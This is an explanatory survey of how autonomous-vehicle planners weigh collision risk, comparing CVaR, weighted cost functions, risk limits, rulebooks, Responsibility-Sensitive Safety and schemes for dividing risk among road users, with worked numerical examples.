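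Value at risk is the loss at the edge of the worst 1% of outcomes. It is 0 for the trajectory with the rare disaster because 99.99% of outcomes involve no loss, so a planner that minimised it would choose that trajectory. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) rejects value at risk as a measure of tail risk because it ignores the severity of losses beyond that edge. The paper uses conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead, which averages the losses within the worst share of outcomes. For the rare disaster, the worst 1% consists of the 0.01% of outcomes that lose 1,000 and another 0.99% that lose nothing, so the average is 0.0001 × 1,000 / 0.01 = 10.

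Some papers define CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the value at risk. This works for smoothly varying quantities, but most trajectories end with no loss at all. Since the value at risk for the rare disaster is 0, every outcome would qualify and the "tail" average would be 0.1. A formula in *DRCC-LPVMPC* (2026), a paper on data-driven vehicle control, avoids the problem:

*CVaR = min over c of { c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / ε }*

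Here *L* is the loss, *ε* is the share of worst outcomes and *c* is a trial cut-off. The lowest value is 1 for the frequent loss, at a cut-off of 1, and 10 for the rare loss, at a cut-off of 0.

CVaR makes less difference in routine driving than in the table. If a trajectory's collision probability is below 1%, all its losses fall within the worst 1% of outcomes, so its CVaR is exactly 100 times its expected loss. If this is true of every candidate, the two measures rank them identically. To treat rare disasters differently from slightly more likely minor collisions, the planner would have to use a tail much smaller than 1%.

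### Giving severe outcomes more weight

A designer who thinks disasters deserve extra weight can put that weight into the loss and still take an average. Squaring the losses makes the expected loss 0.1 for the frequent event and 100 for the rare one. Averaging therefore meets the objection as long as the loss scale reflects how much worse disasters are.

Some frequent loss will still have the same score as the rare disaster. With squared losses, for example, a 10% chance of losing about 31.6 also scores 100. But CVaR over the worst 1% of outcomes is the same for a 10% chance of losing 1 as for a 50% chance. A planner that minimised only CVaR would therefore have no reason to prefer the trajectory with four fifths fewer collisions, even though its average loss over all outcomes is lower.

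To give severe outcomes extra weight, the designer would also need to weight the actual outcomes before averaging them. Geisslinger and colleagues measure harm as the probability of a serious injury, so ten collisions with a harm of 0.1 cause one serious injury on average, as does one collision with a harm of 1. Squaring harm would make the ten collisions together count for only a tenth as much as the single one. It also wouldn't distinguish deaths from other serious injuries, because this scale treats them alike.

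Giving more weight to severe outcomes makes errors in their probabilities more important. If the true chance of the disaster is 0.02% instead of 0.01%, the expected loss rises by 0.1 and the expected squared loss by 100. Kaplan and Garrick want a family of risk curves to show how uncertain the probabilities are. A steeper loss scale adds no information about that uncertainty, so it doesn't answer this part of their argument.

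Geisslinger and colleagues add a separate penalty for the greatest possible harm, regardless of its probability, and Li and Okhrin adopt it to account for rare catastrophes. The penalty raises the greatest harm to a power of at least 1. With a power of 2, harms of 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.25 and 0.01, so mild collisions have less influence. The penalty ensures that a disaster counts even if it is unlikely, but it also gives a one-in-a-billion crash as much weight as an equally harmful crash that is certain.

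### Planners that use CVaR

Several driving planners from 2025 and 2026 use CVaR, but mostly to measure how close the vehicle comes to others rather than how badly people would be hurt. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) applies it to the shortfall from a safe distance across sampled predictions. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) averages the smallest clearances between vehicle outlines, then uses recorded outcomes to calibrate the result. Distance is convenient because it varies even when there is no collision, so the values in the tail are not all zero. Planners of this kind are more cautious about unlikely movements, but they treat being half a metre too close to a pedestrian the same as being half a metre too close to a lorry.

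*RiSE-Drive* (2026) combines the average with the tail. It is an end-to-end system, meaning that a learned model turns camera images directly into candidate trajectories. It scores each candidate under many predicted futures, with higher scores being better, and ranks the candidates by:

*mean − a × (mean − average of the worst scores) − b × spread*

With *a* and *b* at 0, only the mean counts. Raising *a* to 1 replaces the mean with the tail average, and *b* penalises candidates whose scores vary a lot between futures. A setting between the extremes includes the frequent minor losses that CVaR leaves out, but the designer has to choose both weights.

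In CVaR, the risk tolerance percentage sets which part of the distribution the controller considers. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2025), which uses CVaR to protect vulnerable road users, notes that a tolerance of 5% does not mean the system is under 5% risk. Requiring zero tail risk at every step can leave the vehicle with no permitted action, so *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* allows a capped amount of tail risk and penalises the controller for using it.

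### What tail estimates demand of the data

Small tails contain few samples. *RiSE-Drive* rounds the number of samples in the tail up to a whole number, so with 20 predicted futures, a "worst 1%" would be one sample, or the worst 5%. Even with 1,000 samples, only ten would fall in the worst 1%. About 90% of the time, none of the 1,000 would include the 0.01% disaster, and the estimated CVaR would be 0. Otherwise, the estimate would be at least 100, although the true value is 10. A sampled average would be just as unreliable for this disaster, but for a quantity such as clearance, it can use all 1,000 samples, while CVaR can use only ten.

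Janson and colleagues show that a probability *p* estimated from *m* samples has a relative error of about 1/√(*mp*). Estimating a probability of one in 10,000 to within about 10% therefore takes a million samples. They reduce this number with importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often and gives each one less weight. For example, a planner could simulate a cyclist's sudden swerve 100 times as often as predicted and count each one as a hundredth of a swerve. The estimate is still correct on average, but there is no general method for choosing which cases to oversample.

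Li and Okhrin had a similar problem in training because the risk costs in their driving data were usually close to zero, with occasional spikes. Their planner therefore rarely encountered the situations that mattered most, so they made it replay experiences more often when it had badly mispredicted their reward or risk.

A formula can replace sampling if the designer assumes a shape for the distribution. *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) assumes Gaussian errors, which allow an exact formula for CVaR. It requires a larger safety margin when the other driver's behaviour is harder to predict. Under a Gaussian, the average of the worst 1% is 2.67 standard deviations from the mean, and the average of the worst 0.1% is 3.37. With a mean clearance of 2 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, those averages are 0.67 and 0.32 metres. The second figure depends almost entirely on the assumed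 shape, because few datasets contain enough similar encounters to check it.

*DRCC-LPVMPC* adds a safety margin in case its data misrepresent the true distribution. Part of the formula divides this margin by the tail share, so moving from the worst 10% to the worst 1% makes it ten times as large, and the vehicle has to drive more cautiously to make up for limited data.

Drawing more samples from a prediction model does not correct the model's errors. With a poorly calibrated model such as Social-LSTM, the supposed worst 1% would include fairly ordinary behaviour. Samples also cannot include events that the model leaves out, such as an undetected pedestrian appearing. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a category for scenarios that nobody has thought of, and estimating its probability partly from the fact that none has happened yet. For a planner, that probability would have to come from driving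 records.

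## Choosing a trajectory with costs, limits and rules

The trajectory with the lowest risk often makes the least progress, so a planner can't choose by risk alone. It can treat risk as one cost alongside delay and discomfort, or reject trajectories whose risk exceeds a limit. It can also follow rules, such as a minimum following distance, that don't require it to calculate an expected loss.

### Risk as one cost among several

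Geisslinger uses a weighted sum of costs, which is a common method in trajectory planning:

*J = w_R J_risk + w_M J_mobility + w_C J_comfort*

The mobility cost *J_mobility* rises when a trajectory makes slow progress, and the comfort cost *J_comfort* rises with hard acceleration and jerky movement. The designer sets each weight *w*, and the planner follows the candidate trajectory with the lowest total.

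The weights determine how much injury risk the planner will accept to save time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a second of delay adds 1 point to a trajectory's cost and a serious injury that is certain to happen adds 10 million. The planner will then accept up to an extra one-in-10-million chance of a serious injury to save one second. A fleet that made a million trips a day and saved ten seconds on each at that rate would cause about one more serious injury every day. A designer who adjusts the weights only until the car drives smoothly also sets this trade-off, perhaps without calculating it.

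The rate can also change during a drive. Geisslinger's planner accepts more risk as the car falls further below its target speed. If the mobility cost were the square of the shortfall in m/s, it would be 4 for a car driving 2 m/s too slowly and 64 for a car stuck behind a scooter and driving 8 m/s too slowly. The planner would then accept 16 times as much risk to get the second car back to its target speed.

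### Google's patent on a hidden traffic light

A patent granted to Google in 2015 works through a calculation of this kind. An autonomous vehicle is waiting behind a large truck that partly hides a traffic light. The vehicle could see the light better from the left-hand lane, but moving there would expose it to other traffic. The patent lists what could go wrong and multiplies each event's magnitude by its probability to get a penalty:

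| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large truck hits the vehicle | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits it | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left-hand lane hits it from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| It hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Its camera loses useful information | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses useful information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
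| The move disrupts a planned right turn | 50 | 100% or 0% | 50 or 0 |

The penalties add up to 8 if the vehicle is going straight on and 58 if it plans to turn right. Knowing the state of the light is worth 100 points. The vehicle has a 90% chance of identifying it correctly from the left-hand lane, which gives an expected value of 90 points. But it already has a 60% chance from behind the truck, so changing lanes adds only 30 points. If the vehicle is going straight on, the score is 30 − 8 = 22. This is above the patent's example threshold of 10, so the vehicle changes lanes. If it plans to turn right, the score is 30 − 58 = −28, so it stays where it is.

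Using the full 90 points instead of the gain of 30 would change the second decision. The score would be 90 − 58 = 32, and the vehicle would leave the lane it needed for its turn. The risk of staying should likewise be subtracted from the risk of moving, because another car could also hit the vehicle while it waits behind the truck. The worked example counts the whole risk of the new position, although the patent also allows this subtraction.

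The pedestrian accounts for only about 2% of the total collision probability in the table but 15% of the collision penalties, so severity has a real influence on the choice. The table also implies an alarming trade-off. The penalty is 50 points for disrupting a right turn and 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian, so the vehicle would accept a one-in-2,000 chance of hitting someone to keep its turn.

The numbers in the patent are given only as illustrations. A patent shows what a company wanted to protect, so this one is not evidence that Google ever deployed the method or these numbers.

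### Limits and validity levels

With a limit on risk, saving time can no longer justify an arbitrarily dangerous manoeuvre. Geisslinger and colleagues call their limit the maximum acceptable risk and use it to sort trajectories into four validity levels, from best to worst:

1. The trajectory is valid.
2. Its risk exceeds the maximum acceptable risk.
3. It includes a collision on the planned path.
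4. The vehicle is physically unable to drive it.

The planner considers only the highest level that contains at least one trajectory, so the vehicle always has one to follow despite the limit. If there are valid trajectories, the planner compares them by risk, mobility and comfort. If there are none, it compares only the risk costs, which combine several principles for dividing risk among people. It returns to the full cost function once a valid trajectory is available again.

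With limits, a planner can also choose compromises that it would never choose by minimising a weighted sum. Suppose overtaking a scooter quickly has 10 units of risk and no delay, waiting behind it has no risk and 10 seconds of delay, and overtaking slowly with a wide gap has 6 of each. With equal weights, the slow pass totals 12 and the other two options total 10 each. With any other weights, at least one of those two still has a lower total than the slow pass, so the planner never chooses the slow pass. If the planner instead limits risk to 7 units, which excludes the quick pass, and then minimises delay, it chooses the slow pass.

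Geisslinger simulated a similar decision on a rural road, with a slow scooter ahead and heavy oncoming traffic. The car overtook when there was no risk limit, but with a limit of 10⁻⁷ (one in 10 million) it stayed behind at a safe distance, although the software had no rule about overtaking or following distance. This worked only because the planner looked two seconds ahead. With a horizon of one second, it could not properly assess the risk of overtaking and might have started a dangerous manoeuvre.

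Geisslinger also ran the planner with different limits in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some of them designed to be dangerous:

| Maximum acceptable risk | Average risk | Total harm from collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3.83 × 10⁻⁵ | 15.21 |
| 10⁻³ | 3.38 × 10⁻⁵ | 14.13 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2.62 × 10⁻⁵ | 13.32 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.46 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.00 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.48 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.73 |

A limit of 10⁻⁵ reduced total harm by 21%, but a stricter one did slightly worse. Geisslinger's explanation is that the other simulated road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did, so slowing down or stopping could cause a collision that a real driver would have prevented. The results support having a limit but are weak evidence for any particular value.

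A limit also works less well if the planner has no good way to choose among trajectories when all of them exceed it. Geisslinger added limits to a planner that otherwise ignored risk. Its average risk fell from 1.08 × 10⁻⁴ without a limit to 7.13 × 10⁻⁵ with a limit of 10⁻⁴, but rose to 8.63 × 10⁻⁵ with a limit of 10⁻⁶. This is probably because few trajectories met the strictest limit, and the planner had no risk cost to guide its choice among the rest.

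The validity levels can produce a poor choice, because the third level treats all planned collisions alike. Suppose a car can either bump a stationary vehicle, which is certain to cause a harm of 0.02, or squeeze past a pedestrian, with a 20% chance of a collision that would cause a harm of 0.5. The risks are 0.02 and 0.1 respectively. If the planned path past the pedestrian involves no collision, it ranks a level higher, and the planner chooses it even though its risk is five times as high.

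### Limiting probability or expected severity

A designer can limit either collision probability or risk, and each limit can permit a manoeuvre that the other forbids. In a hypothetical example, the limit is 0.01% for collision probability or 10⁻⁵ for risk.

| Manoeuvre | Collision probability | Harm | Risk | Probability limit | Risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creep past a parked van | 0.1% | 0.005 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Rejected | Allowed |
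| Pass a cyclist at 50 km/h | 0.005% | 0.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Allowed | Rejected |

A risk limit is equivalent to a probability limit that gets stricter as the possible collision gets worse. With a risk limit of 10⁻⁵, the planner can accept a one-in-500 chance of a collision with a harm of 0.005, but only a one-in-50,000 chance of one with a harm of 0.5. A fixed probability limit strict enough to protect a cyclist also stops the car from squeezing past parked vehicles at walking pace.

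But which trajectories a risk limit rejects depends on the severity formula. In their 2023 study, Tolksdorf and colleagues limited expected severity at every time step. They measured severity as half the absolute difference between *m_e v_e²* and *m_o v_o²*, where *m* is mass, *v* is speed, and the subscripts *e* and *o* mark the ego vehicle and the other vehicle. The difference is zero when two identical cars meet head-on at the same speed, so even a certain collision between them would satisfy any limit on expected severity. A limit on collision probability would reject that trajectory.

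Their simulations show that the chosen limit can strongly affect how a vehicle drives. They represented the two vehicles as circles that touched when their centres were 3 metres apart. With the greatest uncertainty about the other vehicle, the smallest distance between the centres was 10.5 metres at a limit of zero. At the highest limit it was 3.5 metres, which left a gap of half a metre between the vehicles.

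### Who could set the limit

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the risk limit open and want a social consensus among all road users to set it. They also mention letting people choose their own settings. For a risk limit, this creates a conflict, because a passenger who chose a higher limit would arrive sooner while nearby cyclists would bear part of the extra risk.

They start from the safety of human drivers, as the regulations on automated driving do, but they expect the public to demand much greater safety from autonomous vehicles. Governments already make similar choices indirectly when they set speed limits and minimum following distances, which trade safety against traffic flow. A risk limit suitable for a motorway could be far too lax outside a school. Nolte and colleagues note that the European Union ties its acceptance criteria for automated driving to the conditions in which a system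 is designed to operate, while the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping does not mention those conditions.

It is also hard to turn an hourly safety target into a limit for one trajectory. If a vehicle spent an hour at Geisslinger's example limit of 10⁻⁷ for every two-second stretch, the 1,800 stretches would add up to 0.00018 expected serious injuries, or one in about 5,600 hours. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in a million hours, according to *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). Most stretches of a real drive should be far below the limit, so a regulator would need to know how often vehicles come close to it.

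*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains that the United Nations regulation contains both specific and general requirements. Specific requirements, such as a minimum following distance, often come with a measure that a tester can use to pass or fail the vehicle. A general requirement prohibits the system from causing reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, so someone must decide which collisions fit that description before testing it. Checking a maximum acceptable risk would also mean checking the planner's probabilities and harm estimates, even though the limit is a number and so resembles a specific requirement.

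Geisslinger doubts that regulators could require manufacturers to use a particular algorithm, and suggests disclosure or testing instead. Manufacturers could publish the values behind their software, though full disclosure might reveal trade secrets and would explain little about a neural network that people cannot interpret. Regulators could also test vehicles in situations where different ethical principles lead to different trajectories. They would not need access to the code, but they would still have to decide which behaviour was acceptable.

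### Strict priority orders

A rule-based planner can avoid setting exchange rates between its objectives by ranking them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method developed at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule scores an outcome by how badly it breaks the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. When the rules are fully ranked, the planner compares outcomes by the most important rule and uses the next one only to break a tie.

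Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane and the car cannot stop in time, but it can avoid a collision by crossing a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses. The line rule needs no weight, because no number of crossings could outweigh a collision.

The ranking doesn't have to be complete at the start. In another example from Censi and colleagues, a car can pass an obstacle closely while staying in its lane, or leave the lane to give the obstacle more space. They initially leave the rules on lane keeping and clearance unranked, so neither manoeuvre is better. A developer can then rank lane keeping higher, so that the car passes closely, or clearance higher, so that it leaves its lane. Regulators could fix the most important priorities and let developers add the rest, which might suit countries with different driving customs.

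Rules of this kind can account for how serious a violation is. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring a speeding violation by how long and by how much the car exceeds the limit. They suggest measuring an unavoidable collision with a person by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so the car would slow down as much as possible. They also allow a weighted sum of rules that have the same rank. Because every outcome gets a score, there is a least bad option even when all the options are terrible.

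Under strict priority, no gain in a lower-ranked goal, however large, can justify even a tiny loss in a higher-ranked one. If expected harm ranks above progress, the planner must accept an hour's delay to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a scratch, and the safest option may be to leave the car parked. The designer can prevent this by treating very small harms as zero, but that requires a threshold, which raises the same question of who should set it. Strict ranking can also favour a desperate manoeuvre, as with the car that accelerates for a 1% chance of avoiding another vehicle.

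Ranking collisions by blame can conflict with severity too. Censi and colleagues give an example in which a car must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. If avoiding collisions that are the car's fault takes priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stays in its lane. That may well be the less harmful choice here, but the same ranking would keep the car in its lane even if staying would kill someone and swerving would only scrape the oncoming vehicle's side.

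### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical conditions, based on five rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Give right of way, and do not assume that others will.
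- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For two cars travelling in the same direction, RSS calculates the minimum safe distance as:

*d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)*

The rear and front cars have speeds *v_r* and *v_f*, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst behaviour that counts as reasonable under RSS. The front car brakes hard, at *b_f*, while the rear car accelerates at *a* throughout the response time and then brakes at only *b_r*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

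Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds and *a* is 2 m/s². The rear car will brake at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car might brake at up to 8 m/s². The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b_r* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof starts from a safe gap. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe, and the proper response then leaves enough room to stop. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe, so the rear car never hits the front one as long as the assumptions hold.

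RSS has formulas for other situations too, such as two cars driving towards each other, where both have to brake. The vehicle works out its proper response to each nearby car separately and then obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. The calculation doesn't use the probability that the car in front will brake or the severity of a crash, so for the same speeds and braking assumptions, the safe distance is the same behind a motorcycle as behind a lorry.

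The safe distance depends strongly on the braking assumptions. If the front car could brake at 10 m/s², the distance in the example would rise to about 45 metres, and if it could stop instantly, to 65 metres. If the rear car could be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the distance would fall to 22 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because stricter assumptions make the guarantee more reliable but obstruct traffic. Choosing them still involves a trade-off between safety and progress, even though RSS doesn't put a number on an injury.

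### The dispute between expected loss and rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that driving data alone cannot show that a planner is safe. They assume that society will demand a fatality rate of one per billion hours, a thousand times lower than for human drivers. Showing this statistically would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

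Logical rules can be checked without waiting for crashes. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) pairs each safety condition with a proper response and proves that the response works. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses formal verification, which applies mathematical proof to a model of the system, to show that cars keep enough distance to stop. These proofs hold only under their assumptions. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* assumes, for example, that the car in front stops no faster than its brakes allow, which is false if that car crashes into a stationary lorry.

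Both approaches therefore depend on numbers that can't be derived mathematically, but the numbers in RSS are easier to check after a crash. Investigators can often establish whether the front car braked harder than 8 m/s². To judge whether the planner was right to give a cyclist a 2% chance of swerving, they would need to compare many similar predictions with what happened.

Expected loss can rank any set of options, however bad they are. The fifth rule of RSS requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, but this does not help it choose between two unavoidable collisions. RSS also treats the safe distance as a strict threshold, so a car that is one metre too close has the same minimum duty to brake as one that is 20 metres too close.

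To keep its rules consistent, RSS limits how a car can respond to a tailgater. If the gap ahead is slightly too small and a lorry is following very closely, RSS requires the ego vehicle to brake, even if the most likely serious crash is the lorry hitting it from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring a front car to accelerate when another approaches fast from behind. They found that this could contradict its duty to brake for the car ahead, and that resolving such conflicts would take more computation because all the vehicles would have to be considered together. A planner that minimises expected loss would do that calculation and might brake more gently, provided its estimates for both crashes were good enough.

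Geisslinger also worries that planners relying only on responsibility might put avoiding blame ahead of preventing accidents. Blame is still of some use as a guide, because drivers can share a road only if they can expect others to follow the rules. But a collision that is legally the lorry driver's fault can injure the ego vehicle's passengers just as badly.

A designer can use both methods, because RSS doesn't prescribe how a planner generates or scores trajectories. The planner could discard trajectories that violate RSS and choose among the rest by expected loss, travel time and comfort. If none complied, it could choose by expected loss alone, much as Geisslinger and colleagues do when no trajectory is valid. The planner would then follow a provable rule in ordinary traffic and still have a way to choose in an emergency. This would not help with the tailgater if full braking complied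 with RSS, because the planner would discard the gentler option before comparing risks.

### What companies disclose

Companies publish their general methods more often than the numbers behind a vehicle's choices. Censi and colleagues wrote that nuTonomy's cars planned with ranked rules, but they cautioned in a footnote that their examples were not the exact specification and might not represent current or future products. Mobileye published the formulas for RSS and left the parameter values to discussions with regulators.

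*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes how Waymo decides whether its system is safe enough. The company defines hazards and acceptance criteria, and uses indicators such as avoided incidents, completed journeys and compliance with driving rules. It treats the criteria as predictions until deployment and then refines them. This process assesses the safety of the whole system, so it doesn't show how the planner weighs a likely minor collision against an unlikely severe one.

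Tesla uses an end-to-end neural network to drive its cars. According to Teslarati, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems" and learn human values from human driving data. One example is whether to briefly enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. Elluswamy also used a trolley-problem example in a February 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*.

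A network trained this way may have no separate weight for injury that Tesla could publish. Its trade-offs are spread across the whole network, and outsiders would have to infer them from how the car drives. Human driving data probably contains many decisions about puddles but very few about which of two serious crashes to accept, so handling puddles well is weak evidence that the network would choose well between crashes.

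None of these accounts gives a harm value, a risk limit or the relative weight of injury and delay for a deployed vehicle. An outsider therefore cannot tell from them whether a given company's planner would brake and accept a likely minor collision or swerve and risk an unlikely head-on crash.

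## Whose losses count and how they are shared

The same manoeuvre can be safe for one person and dangerous for another, so an instruction to minimise risk has to specify whose risk. A planner that counted only harm to its own passengers would assign almost no loss to hitting a pedestrian.

The question also arises in manoeuvres that almost always end safely. Suppose an autonomous vehicle can either pass a cyclist closely or leave a wide gap by crossing the centre line, which brings it nearer to an oncoming car. The table shows invented risks, in expected serious injuries per 10 million overtakes.

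| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the ego vehicle's passenger | 1 | 4 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 1 | 4 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 7 | 2 |
| Total risk | 9 | 10 |
| Greatest harm to anyone in a collision | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Compared with the wide pass, the close pass lowers the risk to the passenger and the oncoming driver but raises the risk to the cyclist. The total risk is slightly lower with the close pass. A planner that protected only its passenger would also choose the close pass, even if the cyclist's risk were 700 instead of 7.

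### Four terms for dividing risk

Geisslinger and colleagues argue that no single principle divides risk acceptably, so they combine four in the risk part of their cost function:

*J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R*

The first term, *J_B*, is the average risk over all road users, so it ranks trajectories in the same order as total risk. In the example, *J_B* is 3 for the close pass and 3.3 for the wide one.

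The equality term, *J_E*, is the average difference in risk between every pair of road users. In the close pass, the passenger and the oncoming driver have equal risks, and each differs from the cyclist's by 6, so the average difference is (0 + 6 + 6) / 3 = 4. In the wide pass it is (0 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1.3. If the planner gives these two terms equal weight and ignores the others, the total is 7 for the close pass and 4.7 for the wide pass. The planner therefore gives the cyclist more room, although this adds one expected injury per 10 million overtakes.

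The third term, *J_M*, penalises the greatest possible harm, whatever its probability. It is lower for the close pass, because the wide one could end in a head-on crash.

The responsibility term, *J_R*, reduces the weight of risks that people bring on themselves:

*J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ*

*R* is a person's risk, and *r* is that person's share of responsibility for it, from 0 up to but not including 1. Geisslinger and colleagues base *r* on three things. The first is whether the person is breaking traffic rules. The planner computes the area a road user could physically and legally reach, and assigns that road user responsibility for any possible collision outside it. The second is whether the person is driving a motor vehicle. These drivers get a small share of responsibility however they behave, because heavy vehicles bring more danger into traffic. The third is who is able to act,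 so a driver who runs into the car in front is responsible for that collision.

The term is partly meant to discourage people from stepping in front of autonomous vehicles because they know the vehicles will stop. But Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the planner can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running away from an attacker. They also leave open how large *r* should be for each kind of violation.

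The formula for *J_R* in their preprint appears to contain a mistake, because *J_B* divides the risks by the number of road users but *J_R* does not. With three road users and a cyclist whose *r* is 0.5, the two terms together would multiply the cyclist's risk by 1/3 − 0.5. This is negative, so they would reward the planner for putting the cyclist in more danger, which Geisslinger and colleagues explicitly want to prevent. Dividing *J_R* by the number of road users would fix this, and the cyclist's risk would then count half as much as anyone else's in the total.

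### Conflicts between the terms

A planner can reduce inequality by making the safest person less safe. Suppose it minimizes the sum of the average risk and the difference in risk, weighted equally, and only a passenger and a pedestrian are present, with risks of 1 and 2. The average is 1.5 and the difference is 1, so the sum is 2.5. A trajectory that doubled the passenger's risk and left the pedestrian's unchanged would have an average of 2 and a difference of 0, for a sum of 2. The planner would choose this second trajectory, although it is worse for the passenger and no better for the pedestrian. A designer can prevent this by giving the difference less than half the weight of the average.

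Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the planner more broadly. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, their criticism is that some of the ethical principles have lost their original context and some can directly conflict in certain scenarios.

Geisslinger and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, but their paper partly answers the second point. They include several principles because minimising total risk alone can leave one person with an exceptionally high risk. Some conflict between the principles is therefore intentional, and the weighted sum is a compromise between them. But whether that compromise is fair depends on the weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues leave to a future social consensus.

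The point about context is harder to answer. Geisslinger and colleagues trace the term for the greatest harm to the philosopher John Rawls and say it gives priority to the worst-off. Rawls's theory is about how the least advantaged people fare under a society's basic institutions. The planner's term gives priority to whoever would suffer most in the worst possible crash, even if that crash is extremely unlikely. In the overtaking example, that is someone in the head-on crash, although the cyclist faces the highest risk. The term may be a sensible precaution against disasters, but Rawls's argument gives it little support.

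Equal weights also don't give the terms equal influence. The greatest harm differs by 0.2 between the two passes, while the sum of the other two terms differs by only 0.00000023. In this example, the planner would have to raise the greatest harm to a power of about 30 before the terms for equality and total risk could outweigh the harm of a head-on crash.

### The 2,000-scenario test

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the ego vehicle's risk and a "standard" planner that ignored risk. They ran 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and invented traffic situations for testing planners. The scenarios covered city streets, rural roads and motorways.

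The ethical planner used equal weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues chose as an example rather than a recommendation. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users did not respond to the ego vehicle. The test therefore provides no evidence about that term, including whether it would discourage people from stepping into the road.

Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the comparison used the 100 highest values for each group. Both planners that considered risk produced lower risks than the standard one for every group. The ego vehicle's risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but other road users had much lower risks under the ethical planner, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues describe this as a shift of risk from vulnerable road users to the ego vehicle, in which vulnerable road users gain more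 than the ego vehicle loses. Vulnerable road users still had higher risks than others because the same collision injures them more.

Harm from simulated crashes supported the ethical planner less strongly than the risk values did. Total harm to road users outside the ego vehicle, taken together, was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. Crash harm is the better test because the risk values come from the planner's own estimates, and the planner chooses trajectories partly to reduce them. The simulations show that the planner distributes its estimated risk as intended, but not that it would injure fewer people outside the vehicle than a selfish planner would.

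### Risk as other road users estimate it

Two drivers facing the same possible collision may also have different information. A driver overtaking through another's blind spot may know there is room to cut in safely, while the other driver has no warning and can't predict where the overtaking car will go. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that estimates the risk of each possible collision twice, first using the ego vehicle's uncertainty about the other road user, then using an estimate of the other road user's uncertainty about the ego vehicle.

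The planner can then minimise one of three costs. The egoistic cost uses only the ego vehicle's perspective, the altruistic cost uses only the other road users' perspectives, and the collective cost is the average of the two. Tolksdorf and colleagues tested them in 683 CommonRoad scenarios (547 at T-junctions, 71 with merging traffic and 65 recorded on an American motorway). They set other road users' uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high, because models of what other drivers expect are still rudimentary.

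Compared with egoistic planning, collective planning raised the ego vehicle's risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered that of each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on the uncertainty. Altruistic planning had the worst overall result. It put the ego vehicle at significantly more risk but did not consistently make others much safer than collective planning did.

In one left turn at a T-junction, the egoistic planner turned ahead of an approaching car, while the other two waited for the car to pass. In a merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and took a wider gap further back when they could not. Across the merging scenarios, it covered on average about 2% more distance than the egoistic planner when uncertainty was low and about 1% less when uncertainty was high.

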